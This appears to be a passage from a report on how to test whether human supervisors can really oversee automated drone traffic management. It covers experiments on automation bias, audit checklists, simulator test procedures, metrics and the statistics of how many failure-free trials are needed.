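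*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone experiment that shows how a person can remain in charge with nothing left to decide. In the experiment, 274 people recruited online watched ten videos of a delivery drone in trouble. For each video, they had seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. Simulated decision support left each group with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. A safe action was always available in the first nine situations, but every action led to a crash in the last.

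Participants with a single available action made better and faster decisions than the other groups, and felt less responsible for the crash. Groups with two, four and six actions had similar results on these measures. Restricting people's options therefore improved their performance only when it left them with one action, and the software could probably then have acted alone with similar results. Participants could still reject the action, but across all groups they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. They were not trained supervisors, and their feeling less responsible does not mean that they were. Even so, a company that gives its supervisors only an "accept" button should expect similar results.

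The objection is strong against oversight that exists only on paper, but it does not show that all oversight is like that. Elish notes that when a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, the press blamed the computer, not the operators, partly because investigators had months to find the software fault before the accidents became public. Green's examples come mainly from courts, policing and child welfare, where people disagree about what a correct decision is. In drone traffic management, it is usually clear afterwards whether two aircraft came too close. Most of Zou's participants also found a solution when the planner failed.

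### Authority, staffing and evidence

The best reply to Elish and Green is to define the supervisor's job specifically enough that a test could show it to be impossible. Green proposes a similar requirement, that government agencies prove people can oversee an algorithm before the agencies use it. None of the policies Green reviewed required such a test.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained. An empirical test can show whether people notice and correct errors, but it costs much more and needs specialists in human behaviour. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing where the checklist leaves doubt. The table applies this idea to UTM.

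| Claim | What an auditor can check on paper | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor can land any drone in the area | Written authority and agreements with each drone company | Time from command to response for each company's drones |
| The supervisor has time to act | Maximum number of drones, and cover for breaks | Whether a failure at the busiest moment gets a response in time |
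| The supervisor can recognise an unsafe route | Training records | How many unsafe routes the supervisor catches without an alert |
| The supervisor may put safety before delivery | Pay rules and a policy on precautionary landings | Whether the supervisor lands a drone when a delivery is at stake |

If a company cannot support one of these claims, it should stop relying on the supervisor for that task. It could land drones automatically, reduce traffic or keep drones out of the area. Leaving the supervisor in place and adding a warning to the training manual would create the crumple zone that Elish describes.

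### A test procedure

A company can test its oversight in a simulator with the software, screens and staff it will use in service. This sequence combines the evaluations proposed by Green and by Langer and colleagues with the failures most relevant to UTM.

1. Define the failures. They should include a planner that finds no route, a helicopter position that is 40 seconds old, a drone that ignores a closed area, a command that never arrives, and an unsafe route that sets off no alert.
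2. For each failure, write down which responses would be correct and the latest moment at which they would work. Doing this before the test prevents the company from deciding afterwards that whatever the supervisor did was reasonable.
3. Introduce the failures without warning, at unpredictable times in shifts of normal length. Some shifts should contain no failure, and some should contain false alerts.
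4. Record what the supervisor does and how the traffic develops until every drone is safe and the supervisor has caught up with the rest of the work.
5. Run the same traffic through the automation without a supervisor.

It is hard to surprise people in a test because they expect something to happen. Planner failures occurred in half of the runs in Zou's live-traffic experiment, while a real supervisor might wait weeks for one. The first failure each person sees is therefore the most realistic, and the company should report it separately. Supervisors should also believe that the routes come from the real software. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI system rather than a person.

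Several measurements are necessary because each can give a false impression when used alone.

| Measurement | How to take it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | From the first sign of the failure in the data to the supervisor's first reaction | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Correct interventions | Share of failures with a suitable response before the deadline | Lucky guesses |
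| Unnecessary interventions | Actions in traffic that was already safe | Sensible caution, given what the supervisor knew |
| Separation | Smallest distance between aircraft, and number of losses | Poor decisions that happened to end well |
| Workload | Questionnaire after each run | Short peaks |
| Recovery | Time until all drones are safe and the supervisor has caught up | A second problem missed in the meantime |

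The share of failures a supervisor detects before the deadline is more informative than the average detection time, which leaves out failures the supervisor never notices. If a supervisor notices eight failures after 10 seconds each and never notices two others, the average is 10 seconds, but the share detected before the deadline is 80%.

### Comparing the supervisor with the automation alone

People can also make things worse. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off cooling pumps that had started automatically. Elish explains that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so they thought there was too much water when there was too little. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI system. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in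 which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That average cannot predict the result for a particular UTM service, but a company should not assume that adding a person helps.

A test with many failures can make a supervisor look much more useful than they will be in service. These figures are invented:

| | Automation alone | Automation with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
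| Losses of separation in 100 runs with a planner failure | 30 | 10 |
| Losses of separation in 900 normal runs | 0 | 5 |
| Total in the test | 30 | 15 |
| Expected losses in a million runs in service | 300 | 5,650 |

In the test, the supervisor halves the number of losses. The last row assumes that the planner fails only once in 1,000 runs in service. In a million runs, the supervisor would then prevent 200 losses in the 1,000 runs where the planner fails, but cause 5,550 losses by intervening unnecessarily in the 999,000 normal runs. The supervisor would make this service safer only if it caused fewer than one loss in about 5,000 normal runs. A company therefore has to weight its test results by how often each situation occurs in real traffic.

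A test should also compare the supervisor with a simple automatic fallback. A person may do better than a planner that leaves a drone on a dangerous course, but no better than one that lands the drone at a fixed deadline. Green's analysis suggests that a person is more likely to improve on an algorithm when a decision needs discretion, such as whether a medical drone or a police helicopter should wait, than when it follows a fixed rule, such as keeping aircraft 1,000 metres apart.

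### What awareness questions and workload ratings miss

Separation data show what happened to the aircraft, but not whether the supervisor understood it. To find out, researchers often stop the simulation, hide the screen and ask questions known as situation-awareness probes. "Where is the helicopter?" tests perception, "Which drone has to give way?" tests understanding, and "Which two aircraft will be closest in one minute?" tests prediction. These answers are more useful than supervisors' ratings of how aware they felt, because they can be marked right or wrong.

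Probes measure what a person can remember at one moment. A good supervisor may not memorise a drone's battery level, since a glance at the screen is enough. The questions also give hints, because someone who has just had to name the drone that must give way will probably watch for it when the simulation resumes. Asking questions while the traffic keeps moving avoids hiding the screen, but gives the supervisor another task. One solution is to leave probes out of the runs that measure detection time. Even perfect answers do not show that the supervisor would act correctly or have time to do so.

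NASA-TLX, the workload questionnaire that Zou used, measures how demanding a task felt. People rate six aspects of the task's workload, usually on scales from 0 to 100. Researchers either average the six ratings or weight them by importance. To set the weights, each person picks the more important aspect in each of the 15 possible pairs. The scores can show whether one display is more tiring than another, or whether supervisors needed exceptional effort to handle a failure.

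The workload questionnaire has no score that separates safe from unsafe work. People also fill it in afterwards, so one rating has to cover 28 quiet minutes and two overwhelming ones. A supervisor who never noticed a failure may report a low workload. Evaluators therefore need to read the ratings together with data on failure detection and drone separation.

### How many successful trials are enough

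If 16 supervisors each face one failure and all of them handle it correctly, the result sounds convincing. But if the true chance of mishandling such a failure is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If supervisors correctly handle all 16 failures in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which they mishandle failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. Supervisors who mishandle one failure in six would still get a perfect result by luck about 5% of the time.

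| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show with 95% confidence that supervisors fail less than once in 1,000 times, a test needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. When there are many trials and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. If a supervisor fails once, the test needs about 4,700 trials.

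The trials must also be independent, which repeated trials with the same people are not. A supervisor who misreads an alert once is likely to misread it again, and one who has seen a failure is better prepared for the next. Suppose 16 supervisors complete 200 trials each, and results from the same person have a correlation of only 0.05. By a standard approximation, the 3,200 trials give as much information as 3,200 ÷ (1 + 199 × 0.05), or about 292, independent ones. That is enough to rule out a failure rate much above 1%, but far too few to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

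The planner and its supervisors are easier to test separately, since supervisors matter mainly when the automation fails. A computer can run the planner through tens of thousands of simulated flights without a supervisor. If those runs show that the planner fails at most once in 10,000 flights, and 299 independent trials show that supervisors mishandle at most 1% of failures, then the planner and supervisors together fail at most once in a million flights. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. This calculation assumes that real failures resemble the simulated ones and that supervisors do as well on a quiet night as they do in a test. It also leaves out any harm from unnecessary interventions, which the company has to estimate separately, using normal traffic.

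### Logs, repeated training and incident reviews

A running service produces far more normal traffic than any simulator study. A useful log records when an alert appeared, what the screen showed, when the supervisor acted, when the drone responded and how close the aircraft came to each other. The company can use this log to check whether supervisors have as much time as the tests assumed. It can also replay the traffic in a simulator without the supervisor's command to estimate whether an intervention helped.

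Green recommends that agencies track how often people override an algorithm, but the number is hard to interpret. Although some official guidance treats people who nearly always agree with an algorithm as if they were not involved, some of Zou's participants had good reason to leave safe traffic alone. A target for overrides would encourage unnecessary ones. Logs also omit failures that neither the software nor the supervisor noticed, so the company can find these only by comparing the logs with an independent source, such as the airport's own surveillance data.

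Repeated training can expose supervisors to failures that rarely occur in normal traffic. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter system errors in training become better at spotting them later. Green adds that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. If 50 supervisors each practise four times a year, with three unannounced failures each time, the company collects 600 results a year. These results are not fully independent, but a steady rise in missed failures would still be a warning. The scenarios have to change, because otherwise supervisors will learn the particular test rather than how to spot failures.

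Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often to repeat a full test. For UTM, it would be reasonable to repeat it after introducing a new planner, a new display or more drones per person, because any of these changes could make the earlier results outdated.

Incident reviews can find causes that nobody thought to test for. Elish cites Jerome Lederer, a leading accident investigator, who argued in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. Lederer wanted separate categories for errors caused by the design of the aircraft, ignorance, deliberate bad practice, the environment, and psychological or social pressure. UTM reviewers could use similar categories, and should review near misses as well as accidents. They need to reconstruct what the supervisor could see at each moment, because a conflict that is obvious on a replay may have been one of six alerts at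 the time.

Supervisors will report near misses only if doing so is safe for them. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to justify every override in a report may not override when they should. A company could log precautionary landings automatically and require written explanations for only a sample of them. If reviewers find that supervisors had 20 seconds and needed 31, the company has to make the alert come earlier instead of retraining the supervisors.
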